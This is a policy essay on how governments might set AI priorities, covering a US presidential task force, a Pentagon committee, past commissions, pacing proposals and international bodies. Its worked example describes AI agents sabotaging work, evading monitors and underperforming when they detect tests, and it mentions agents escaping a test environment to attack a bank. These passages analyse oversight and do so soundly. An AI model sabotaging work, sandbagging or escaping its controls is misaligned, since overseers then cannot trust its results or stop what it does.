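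The task force has first asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a standing council of outside experts and executives, for a separate study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force will also develop a system for AI companies to warn the government of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael is in charge of building it. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to give such warnings, which implies that they are mostly voluntary for now.

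The leaders seemed to consider reporting mandatory. Stan reports that after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, they said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." They did not name a penalty. The task force has no known subpoena power of its own, but some of its members' agencies have such powers. The FTC, for example, can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business.

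The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to be its main contact with Clayton's group. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommends which to prioritize (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges. The administration can use these powers to act quickly on its priorities, but also to slow cases it dislikes.

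Besides studying the subject, Clayton's group met on 3 December with the companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed on some dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards, and its independent board committee will "aim to" meet. These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask on 1 January which companies have an auditor, but a company without one still faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

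Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her concern about durability is fair, because a president can easily end a task force he announced on social media. In the short run, though, few commissions could bring together the heads of the FTC, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, let alone give them instructions.

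### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to think further ahead. A Senate bill of July 2025, S.2604, proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee there. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly another name for powerful AI.) The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would run it together, according to Congress Docket's summary of the bill. The other members would include the deputy heads of the armed services, the department's chief AI officer and the under secretaries for buying equipment, research and intelligence, a list that includes Michael's post.

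House and Senate negotiators put a version of the bill into the annual defence act, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The act became law on 18 December 2025, less than five months after the bill was proposed. The committee's new name was the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the defence act as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass each year, which makes it a good vehicle for AI provisions.

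The FY2026 NDAA told the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse where AI is heading, its risks and what adversaries are doing, and develop policy for the department's use of AI. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

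The committee has left little public trace so far, which could mean that it is doing nothing or that its work is classified. The January report will be better evidence, if Congress releases any of it. The committee has two advantages over most advisory bodies: its members control the people and programmes they are planning for, and the congressional committees that receive its report write the next defence act. But defence officials will naturally see powerful AI as a military problem, so the committee would be poorly suited to deciding whether retraining clerks should come before protecting water supplies.

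### Commissions that Congress might create

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the commerce secretary, calls on Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission and give it six months to produce a first report. Its members would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, independent experts, and people from AI companies and public-interest groups. They would advise on the government's role, companies' duties, information sharing and the alliances America needs.

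Baird's best idea is probably to put serving legislators on the commission. They would hear the evidence themselves and could introduce the resulting bill, whereas a commission of outsiders would have to persuade them afterwards. But committee leaders are busy, and the negotiations over a bill might move into the commission. Baird doesn't say who would choose the other members or whether the commission could compel AI companies to provide evidence. The second omission matters more, because much of what outsiders know about these companies is what the companies chose to disclose.

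Congress also has narrower proposals before it. A bill from Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds would create an Economy of the Future Commission, and another Senate bill would create a commission on AI ethics. An economic commission could study jobs without settling how to test a model for hacking, and it might attract legislators who would never vote for a regulator. The drawback is that none of its members would have to weigh job losses against a possible attack on the power grid. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse in early January unless they pass by then.

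An earlier attempt is not encouraging. In June 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced the National AI Commission Act, which never reached a vote in the House. It would have created a commission of 20 members, half chosen by Democrats and half by Republicans, to report after six months, one year and two years. If the bill had passed that autumn, the last report would have been due around the end of 2025, before any of the incidents that now dominate the debate.

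### Other countries

The British government used a much quicker process. In July 2024 it asked one person, the technology investor Matt Clifford, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. He made 50 recommendations, which the government published in January 2025 with its response to each. It agreed to carry out 48 in full and two in part.

Ministers accepted a remarkable share of Clifford's recommendations, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them. They had chosen him and asked how to get economic growth out of AI, and most of what he recommended, such as building data centres, they were happy to do. A body that told ministers to give up something they wanted might be more useful, even though they would accept fewer of its recommendations.

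Britain also had a standing council, the AI Council, made up of experts from business and universities. In January 2021 it published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy, which the government produced eight months later. The government had no legal duty to keep the council and wound it up in 2023, the year Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

France set up a temporary commission in September 2023 under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. It delivered 25 recommendations in six months, including one for a large investment fund. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta.

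The European Union's closest equivalent is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which advises the European Commission on general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its role is narrower because it can't decide how Europe divides spending between AI testing and other public needs, such as hospitals. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert. It has better access to evidence than most advisory bodies because it can ask the Commission to use its legal powers to demand documents from a developer.

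China's system relies less on persuasion and more on targets set from above. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. An office drawn from 15 ministries and agencies coordinated the work, advised by a committee of experts. In August 2025 the State Council issued another plan, "AI Plus", with a target of more than 70% adoption for some kinds of AI application by 2027. Officials' careers depend partly on meeting such targets, so priorities in these plans get attention quickly. Local governments may also focus on meeting the target rather than on its purpose, and experts inside the system have little room to say publicly that the target is wrong.

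The table compares the bodies by the steps from mandate to decision. A dash marks a point that the proposal leaves open.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Evidence | Reports to | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | President | On request, or through members' agencies | President and chief of staff | No known duty |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Mostly set by official post | The Pentagon's own | Congress | No known duty |
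| Baird's commission | — | — | Congress | — |
| UK action plan | Ministers | On request | Ministers | No, but they did |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Can ask the Commission to demand it | European Commission | The Commission decides whether to act |
| UK Climate Change Committee | UK and devolved governments | On request | Parliament and devolved legislatures | Yes, every year |

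### How earlier commissions fared

Baird relies on two precedents with very different records, the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Congress created the first in October 1994. It is usually called the Aspin-Brown Commission, after its two successive chairmen. Some legislators had questioned whether the country still needed the CIA, and the agency had just discovered that one of its officers, Aldrich Ames, had been spying for Moscow. The president chose nine of the 17 members and congressional leaders chose the other eight. The commission reported in March 1996. Baird notes that it proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism, well before most Americans took those threats seriously.

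Congress enacted parts of the plan, including a White House committee on threats that cross borders. But the commission's attempt to give the head of the CIA real control over the other agencies mostly failed, partly because the Pentagon controlled most of their money and wanted to keep that control. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), the political scientist Amy Zegart reviewed 12 studies published between 1991 and 2001, including Aspin-Brown, and found 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies. By September 2001 the government had fully carried out 35 of them, or about 10%, and had done nothing on 268.

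The 9/11 Commission did far better. A November 2002 law gave it ten members, five from each party, and subpoena power, which it used when the Federal Aviation Administration failed to hand over records. It issued its report, with 41 recommendations, in July 2004. By December, Congress had passed a law creating a director of national intelligence, the post that Clayton now holds.

The other recommendations took longer. The former commissioners raised private money to keep a small organisation going, and in December 2005 they graded the government on all 41:

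| Grade | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 9 |
| D | 12 |
| F | 5 |
| Incomplete | 2 |

Congress passed a second law in 2007, after the other party had taken control. In 2011 a group led by the same two chairmen counted nine recommendations as unfinished. One was that Congress should simplify its oversight of intelligence and homeland security, which would have required powerful committee chairs to give up jurisdiction. The chairmen were judging the response to their own work, but they had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

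The 9/11 Commission benefited from several things that Aspin-Brown had lacked. Nearly 3,000 people had died, and their families lobbied Congress persistently. The members held dramatic public hearings and agreed on every recommendation. They reported in the middle of a presidential campaign, when neither candidate wanted to appear indifferent. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), a broader study of such commissions, found that they achieve more when they follow a crisis.

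A commission that reports when emotions are high can get bad ideas enacted as well as good ones, so adoption doesn't prove that its advice was good. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued at the time that Congress had rushed to reorganise the intelligence agencies and that the new director would add a layer of bureaucracy without preventing surprise attacks.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is the closest precedent in subject matter. Congress created it in the defense act of August 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. Leaders of the relevant congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the rest. The commission issued a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021 and closed that October. No public body was responsible for tracking what happened to its recommendations,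 so its record is harder to measure than the 9/11 Commission's.

The commission's main successes came before its final report. It sent Congress recommendations in batches, many with draft legal text, and Congress put several straight into the defence act for 2021. One had the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary. Another allowed the department to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. Congress ordered a similar committee in 2025, which suggests that the first had not settled the matter.

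The commission's more expensive and disruptive proposals were less successful. It wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026, but actual spending stayed at a small fraction of that. It also wanted a White House technology council led by the vice president, which President Biden did not create. Congress did spend about $52 billion on the chip industry in 2022, more than the commission had asked for, but a global chip shortage and fear of China would probably have led it to do so anyway.

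A recommendation is most likely to be adopted when it is small, comes with legal text and fits into a bill that has to pass. Large changes seem to need a crisis and people who keep pressing for years. Changes of any size often fail if they take power or money from the people who must approve them.

### Would a commission delay action?

Legislators can propose a commission to avoid voting against a bill they dislike. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has his own bill for compulsory testing, raised a similar concern about the Super Intelligence Force, questioning whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

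Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies immediately, while the commission works on the rest. This is sensible in principle, but opponents of a safety review could still ask Congress to wait for the commission's findings. A bill could make that harder by combining the commission with the urgent measures, so that legislators could not vote for the commission alone.

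It is also unclear that a lack of advice is what delays governments. In September 2025 Canada gave an AI strategy task force 30 days to collect ideas. The task force met that deadline, but the strategy, which the government had hoped to publish by the end of the year, slipped into 2026. In the United States, Congress already has several detailed bills on testing, but they lack the votes to pass. A commission might help there if a bipartisan report made nervous legislators feel safer voting for the bills. It would add little on questions where the parties already understand each other and still disagree.

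Advice is missing on other questions. Nobody has worked out in much detail how the government should divide its limited money and staff among securing networks, preparing for job losses and testing models. Working this out would not delay a testing law.

### Capture by the people it consults

A commission on AI needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for companies with a financial interest in its advice. Besides Schmidt, the National Security Commission on AI included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing to the government. The commission recommended that the government buy and fund much more AI. Defence officials with no shares in those companies wanted much the same, so the advice may have been honest, but readers could not easily tell whether it was.

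The same difficulty affects the current task force. Trump's science council is now writing the task force's study of AI risk. In March 2026 he appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, among others, to the council. Both signed the White House Accord. Kupor was a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

Openness would help people judge such advice. A federal law from 1972 generally requires official advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings and release their papers. The National Security Commission on AI argued that the law did not apply to it, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued and won in 2020. An executive task force can avoid the law more easily. In a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders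 could take part in meetings without triggering the law's requirements, as long as they had no vote or veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the Super Intelligence Force can probably consult them in private.

Excluding companies altogether would lose too much expertise. As a compromise, the EU requires the members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers but lets them obtain evidence through the Commission. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants outside groups, including hospitals and banks that use AI, to advise an industry standards body. If the companies rejected their advice, the groups could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer the task force had chosen. A priority-setting body could similarly publish the advice it rejects, with its reasons.

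### Reporting in time

A commission that took as long as the slowest of these would report too late to be useful for AI. If Congress created a commission in January 2027, its final report would arrive in summer 2029 at the pace of the National Security Commission on AI, in September 2028 at the pace of the 9/11 Commission, and in mid-2028 at the pace of the Aspin-Brown Commission.

Baird's six months would end in July 2027. Her example of that speed is a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when she ran the foundation. It produced a blueprint for sharing intelligence within six months, and she says agencies began to use the blueprint before the 9/11 Commission absorbed its ideas. Unlike a congressional commission, the task force didn't have to wait for party leaders to agree on members or for Congress to provide a budget. A foundation could start similar work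 on AI now and pass its results to an official commission later.

Of the two American bodies already at work, the Pentagon committee should report by 31 January and the Super Intelligence Force by 12 February. This schedule is quick, but 120 days allows little time for original research, and the science council has to finish its study early enough for the task force to use it.

How much delay matters depends on the advice. A recommendation to restrict a particular model could be obsolete by the time it is published, whereas a recommendation to hire more testers or let them see classified information would probably still be useful two years later. Members can also make advice last longer by tying it to events. For instance, they might recommend that the government release emergency money for hospital security once testers find a model that can break into common medical software unaided. Somebody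 would then have to watch for that event, which a standing council can do more easily than a commission that closes when it reports.

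## The choices a national body has to make

A national priority-setting body is useful only if it says which aim should take priority when two conflict, and what evidence would change its recommendation. Its members may all agree that AI should be safe, that their country should lead, that hospitals should have the best models and that workers shouldn't suffer, but this agreement doesn't help a president choose between those aims. A rival may catch up during an extra month of safety testing, and a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software would also help a criminal find them.

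### Leadership first

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has given the clearest official ranking of priorities. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in India TV News' *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead in AI*. He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet, and that a country in first place can deal with them better. On this view, keeping the lead is a safety measure, and a precaution that gives up much of that lead would make the country less safe.

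According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton rejected a pause but said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it once did with aviation. He thinks consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already address AI's harms. But his aviation comparison supports more regulation than he has proposed, because under a 1926 law the Commerce Department licensed pilots and certified aircraft as well as promoting aviation.

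The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in November 2024. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else, with the government working through contracts with AI companies. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control, commissioner Michael Kuiken accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one.

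Kuiken's answer assumes that whoever builds such a system will control it. If nobody can control it, coming first is no advantage. The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent. Its founders feared a German bomb, but American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. A body that puts leadership first therefore needs good intelligence on how close its rivals are to building such a system.

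### Slowing down if a measured risk appears

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and that the tools for a deliberate slowdown don't exist yet. They did not ask for a slowdown. The letter reached 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier to sign.

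The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is concerned with automated AI research, in which AI models do the work that produces better models. It wants the federal testing centre to draw up guidelines on which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move chips and staff to other work, some to serving customers and building applications, and the rest to making AI safer or society more resilient.

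IFP does not think that present evidence justifies such a step. It also says that a paced industry might still improve its models much faster than today's does. Its proposals for the meantime have to pass five tests:

- They should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They should be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear.
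- They should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chip exports, because a longer American lead would leave more time to deal with a dangerous result. IFP therefore values the lead, as Clayton does, but is willing to give up some of it.

A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI is likely to move faster than governments. The companies would then choose their own thresholds and be tempted to set them high, as they are under self-regulation.

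### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the world already knows enough to slow down. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the scenario's stages. In the late 2020s the two countries agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can monitor. From the early 2030s companies train better models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts. Those systems are kept in secure data centres in case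 they are untrustworthy, and they work on making a superintelligence that does what people intend.

Kokotajlo set out the principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wants to buy time and to have companies publish their research methods, so that outsiders can check them and rivals can catch up. If the deal collapses, he also wants the parties to destroy the data centres built after it was made. Otherwise they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and move even faster.

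The length of the delay is a compromise. Alexander expects the agreement to break down eventually and reports an estimate that hidden chips could produce a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* gives similar reasons for rejecting a complete and permanent pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances, with no fixed end date, until development can proceed safely.

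The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He accepts this risk because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Someone who put the chance of that at 1% would have little reason to accept the plan.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the commentator Dave Friedman raises a serious political objection to the deal. It would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is most likely to reject it for those reasons. Beijing would see a version that preserved America's lead as containment.

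A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also raised a technical objection. He argued that open research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless, so he would restrict what researchers may publish. A co-author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points have force, and a government adopting the plan would have to choose between restricting publication and keeping research open.

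### Capacity and resilience first

Most countries have no frontier developer to slow down. *The Geopolitics of AGI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, says that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, and that European models are six to twelve months behind.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, starts from this weakness. Its first priority is guaranteed access to frontier AI, and it focuses on foreign models because a successful European one would be extremely expensive. It also aims to strengthen the economy and public institutions, and to protect citizens from shocks that AI causes. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows why access comes first, since no European government had a say in it.

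Europe has some bargaining power, mainly because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Centre for Future Generations doubts that Europe can use this power freely. The European Commission adopted a plan in July that includes a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, but The Record notes that the plan has no legal force. The Commission also hasn't given up on building models in Europe. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* covers advice on building European frontier models and getting access to others.

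An American commission reached a related conclusion for a country already strong in AI. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) shares Clayton's goal but says that building frontier models is not enough. It gives equal weight to getting people and businesses to use AI, which it says requires public trust, trained workers, enough electricity and capable allies. It proposes a national scorecard to track progress in each area. The commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would all profit from wider use of AI.

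If a government puts capacity first, much of the work is useful under almost any forecast. Secure hospital software is worth having whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never. IFP adds that a more resilient society can tolerate more capable AI before it needs to slow AI development. But resilience takes years to build, and it may be little help against a system that nobody can control. The government still has to decide what to do if the danger arrives before society is resilient enough.

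### The facts behind the disagreements

Some of these disagreements are about values, but many would shrink if people agreed on the facts.

| Conflict | One order of priority | The opposite order | The factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and caution | Speed first: Clayton | Caution first: AI Futures Project; IFP only above a threshold | Will automated research improve models faster than people can make them safe? |
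| Lead and cooperation | Lead first: Clayton, the US-China commission | Cooperation first: AI Futures Project | How long is the lead, and would China slow if America did? |
| Access and security | Access first: supporters of downloadable models | Security first: US officials who restrict releases | Do attackers or defenders gain more, and how soon will similar models be available anyway? |
| Growth and workers | Growth first: the Trump administration | Workers first: Senator Bernie Sanders | Can new jobs or payments replace lost wages quickly enough? |

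The evidence on speed is mixed. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. Anthropic's measurements suggest that progress has accelerated since its Mythos models, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. Automation might only maintain the present pace of progress, for instance if developers run short of useful data.

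The American lead is probably too short for the United States to pause alone for long. IFP estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models are around eight months behind. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American development would slow China's too. He now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. A task force could test his claim by checking how quickly Chinese developers have matched American advances whose methods stayed secret. Trump has said he does not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, although the two governments have agreed to hold talks. Any joint slowdown would also require each side to check that the other was complying.

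The right balance between access and security may differ by field. In computing, a model that finds a flaw also lets the defender repair it, so there is a good case for giving hospitals and software firms early access. IFP thinks attackers have a large advantage in biology, because they mainly need information while defenders need factories and vaccines. A sensible body might therefore give proven defenders wider access to hacking tools but restrict help with virology.

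Downloadable models make both policies harder because nobody can withdraw them after release. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports Clayton's warning that people can use them for "nefarious" purposes. Anthropic shares the concern but says it has never advocated banning these models. It wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

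Slowing AI research would not necessarily protect workers. Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, partly so that the gains from AI would not go only to the richest people. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and people live on a citizens' dividend that starts at $25,000 a year. Plan A funds the dividend by predicting that the economy will grow by about 85% in a single year, which no large economy has ever done.

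IFP's version of pacing could even make job losses come sooner, since it moves chips from research to products that may replace people. The Atlantic Council's commission recommends retraining, and the European strategy leaves the distribution of AI's gains outside its scope. A national body would have to fill that gap with evidence on how quickly people who lose work to AI find other work.

### A conditional rule from start to finish

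IFP leaves the details of its thresholds to future guidelines, so the figures in this example are invented. A developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to serve customers, 20,000 for automated AI research, 20,000 to train models that its managers have approved and 10,000 for safety and other work.

**The measure.** An outside evaluator runs two tests. The first is a secret set of research problems, on which the best models' scores normally rise by one point a month. In the second, the evaluator plants 200 acts of sabotage in the work of the company's AI agents and counts how many the company's monitoring catches.

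The rule applies only if both conditions are met: the models gain more than three points a month on average over three months, and the monitoring catches less than 95% of the sabotage. A company whose models improve faster than this can continue if its monitoring catches at least 95%.

**Who certifies it.** In March, April and May 2027 the models gain 2, 3 and 5 points, an average of 3.3. In June the monitoring catches 170 of the 200 acts, or 85%. The federal testing centre checks the results and certifies that the company has crossed the threshold. The Commerce Secretary issues an order that takes effect on 1 July. The company can challenge the order in court but must comply in the meantime.

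The company stops its AI agents from starting training experiments without a person's approval. People can't approve many, so automated research now needs only 5,000 chips. Customers notice nothing, and training of the approved models continues.

Of the 15,000 freed chips, 9,000 go to customers, with priority for hospitals and others who are repairing software. The other 6,000 go to safety research, including better monitoring.

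The order restricting the models ends once the monitoring catches at least 190 of 200 newly planted acts in two monthly tests in a row. The models' speed can't be the test, because the order itself slows them down and would keep switching on and off. The monitoring catches 184 acts at the end of July, 191 in August and 192 in September, so the order ends on 1 October. If the company had kept failing, the order would have lapsed after six months unless the testing centre certified the danger again.

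Suppose the models gain two points a month under the order instead of five. Over three months they gain six points instead of 15, which puts the company a little under two months behind where it would have been. Its models are still improving at twice the normal rate. If rivals were eight months behind and kept their own pace, its lead would shrink to just over six months.

Under IFP's softer proposal, crossing a threshold would start a discussion rather than trigger an order. Kokotajlo suggests a blunter rule for the near term, under which companies would use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. This developer would have to move 30,000 chips, twice as many as under the conditional rule, even if there were no sign of danger. But an official could check compliance mostly by looking at how the company uses its chips, and nobody would have to design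 a secret test.

### If the measure is wrong

The research test could overstate the models' ability. If the secret problems leaked into the training data, scores would jump even though the models were no better at research. The company would lose nearly two months unnecessarily, as would patients waiting for whatever the delayed models might have discovered. The 15,000 chips would still be doing useful work, so the loss would not be total. Repeated false alarms would do more damage, because companies and legislators would stop trusting the rule.

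It could also read too low. The problems might miss an important skill, the models might detect the test and underperform, or the company might relabel its automated research as product development. With no order in place, the models would gain 15 points between July and September, or fifteen months of normal progress in three months, while the monitoring missed 15% of sabotage. If the agents attempted real sabotage 20 times, about three attempts would get through. More could get through, since planted sabotage may be easier to spot than anything a capable model devised itself. Kokotajlo worries most about this kind of failure, in which AI systems hide their faults until it is too late to correct them.

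Chance causes errors too. Monitoring that really catches 93% of sabotage has about a one-in-six chance of passing a single test of 200 acts. Requiring two passes in a row cuts this to about one in 36. But monitoring that really catches 96%, which should pass, would fail at least one of its first two tests about a third of the time. A stricter test protects the public better but holds back more companies that have done nothing wrong.

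How strict a national body should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose an order costs $5 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage if the danger were real. It is worth issuing if the chance of real danger is above 1%. Somebody who shares Clayton's fear of losing the lead to China might put the cost of the order at $100 billion, and would issue it only if the chance were above 20%. Two officials could accept the same test results and still disagree about the order. If a national body published the costs it had assumed, its critics could see whether they disagreed with it about the danger from AI or about the cost of falling behind China.

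## Proposals for an international body

A national body can restrain only the developers its government can reach. If American officials ordered a company to slow down, a Chinese rival could carry on, and countries without developers would have no say in what either built. Many governments, scientists and company leaders therefore want an international body as well. They often compare it to the IAEA, but most of those proposed in 2026 would advise, set standards or collect reports rather than send inspectors.

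### What the body could be allowed to do

Suppose a company's agents escape from a test in one country and break into a bank in Barbados. What an international body could do about it depends on its powers:

- An advisory panel could explain in its next report how such escapes happen.
- A standards body could have published rules on sealing test environments, and could tighten them afterwards. Companies could ignore the rules unless national law made them compulsory.
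- An incident registry could warn other countries, provided that somebody reported the escape.
- A body that certifies national regulators could examine how the company's home country had supervised it, and withdraw the country's certificate if the supervision was poor.
- An inspectorate could send people to the data centre to examine the logs and the test environment.
- A body that enforces a ban could order the company to stop, or ask member states to punish the company or its government.

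A group of willing states could set up any of the first three without a treaty. Certification works only if member states treat uncertified countries worse than certified ones. Inspection needs the consent of the country concerned, usually through a treaty, because foreign officials have no right to enter a private data centre. A body would need both inspection and a way to punish violators to enforce a ban.

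Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, faced almost this question at a UN summit in November. She replied that the developer should pay for the damage and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She wants the switch to be a condition of sale, which in principle needs only a contract. But a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so small states have good reason to negotiate such terms together.

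### What the United Nations already has

The UN's main source of advice is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individual experts, and their job is to assess existing research rather than recommend policies. They also write short briefs, the first of which covered the loss of human control and came out on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The second appeared in November and concerned countries that can't build frontier models. It advised that these countries can adapt openly available models or build narrower systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

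Biometric Update reported that the panel called the July attack on Hugging Face one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people could lose control of AI. But the panel can't demand a developer's logs or visit a data centre, so it depends on the developer, the victim and any investigators the developer let in to provide the facts about such an attack.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss AI with scientists, companies and civil society. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026, had never before taken part in an international discussion of AI. The next is due in May 2027. The Dialogue has no inspectors and has made no rules whose compliance an inspector could check.

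The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, writes technical standards. In July, with the backing of 54 governments, it launched a working group on how to identify AI agents and establish whether people can trust them. The agency's security group went from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year, Biometric Update reports. This work could eventually help inspectors, because a standard can specify what records an agent must leave behind. However, the agency can't decide who has to follow the standard, who checks, or what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

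In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI decided not to recommend an international agency for the time being, but said that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute.

### The call launched by Finland and Norway

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway reopened the question of an international body on 21 September 2026 with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. More governments support it than any other current proposal for an institution to help verify what developers do.

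The text is only a few hundred words long and makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution.

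The first request is slightly odd because the signatories ask companies for mandatory tests. A company can later change any rule it sets for itself, so a test is mandatory in the usual sense only when a legislature requires it. Many of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law at home without waiting for an international institution.

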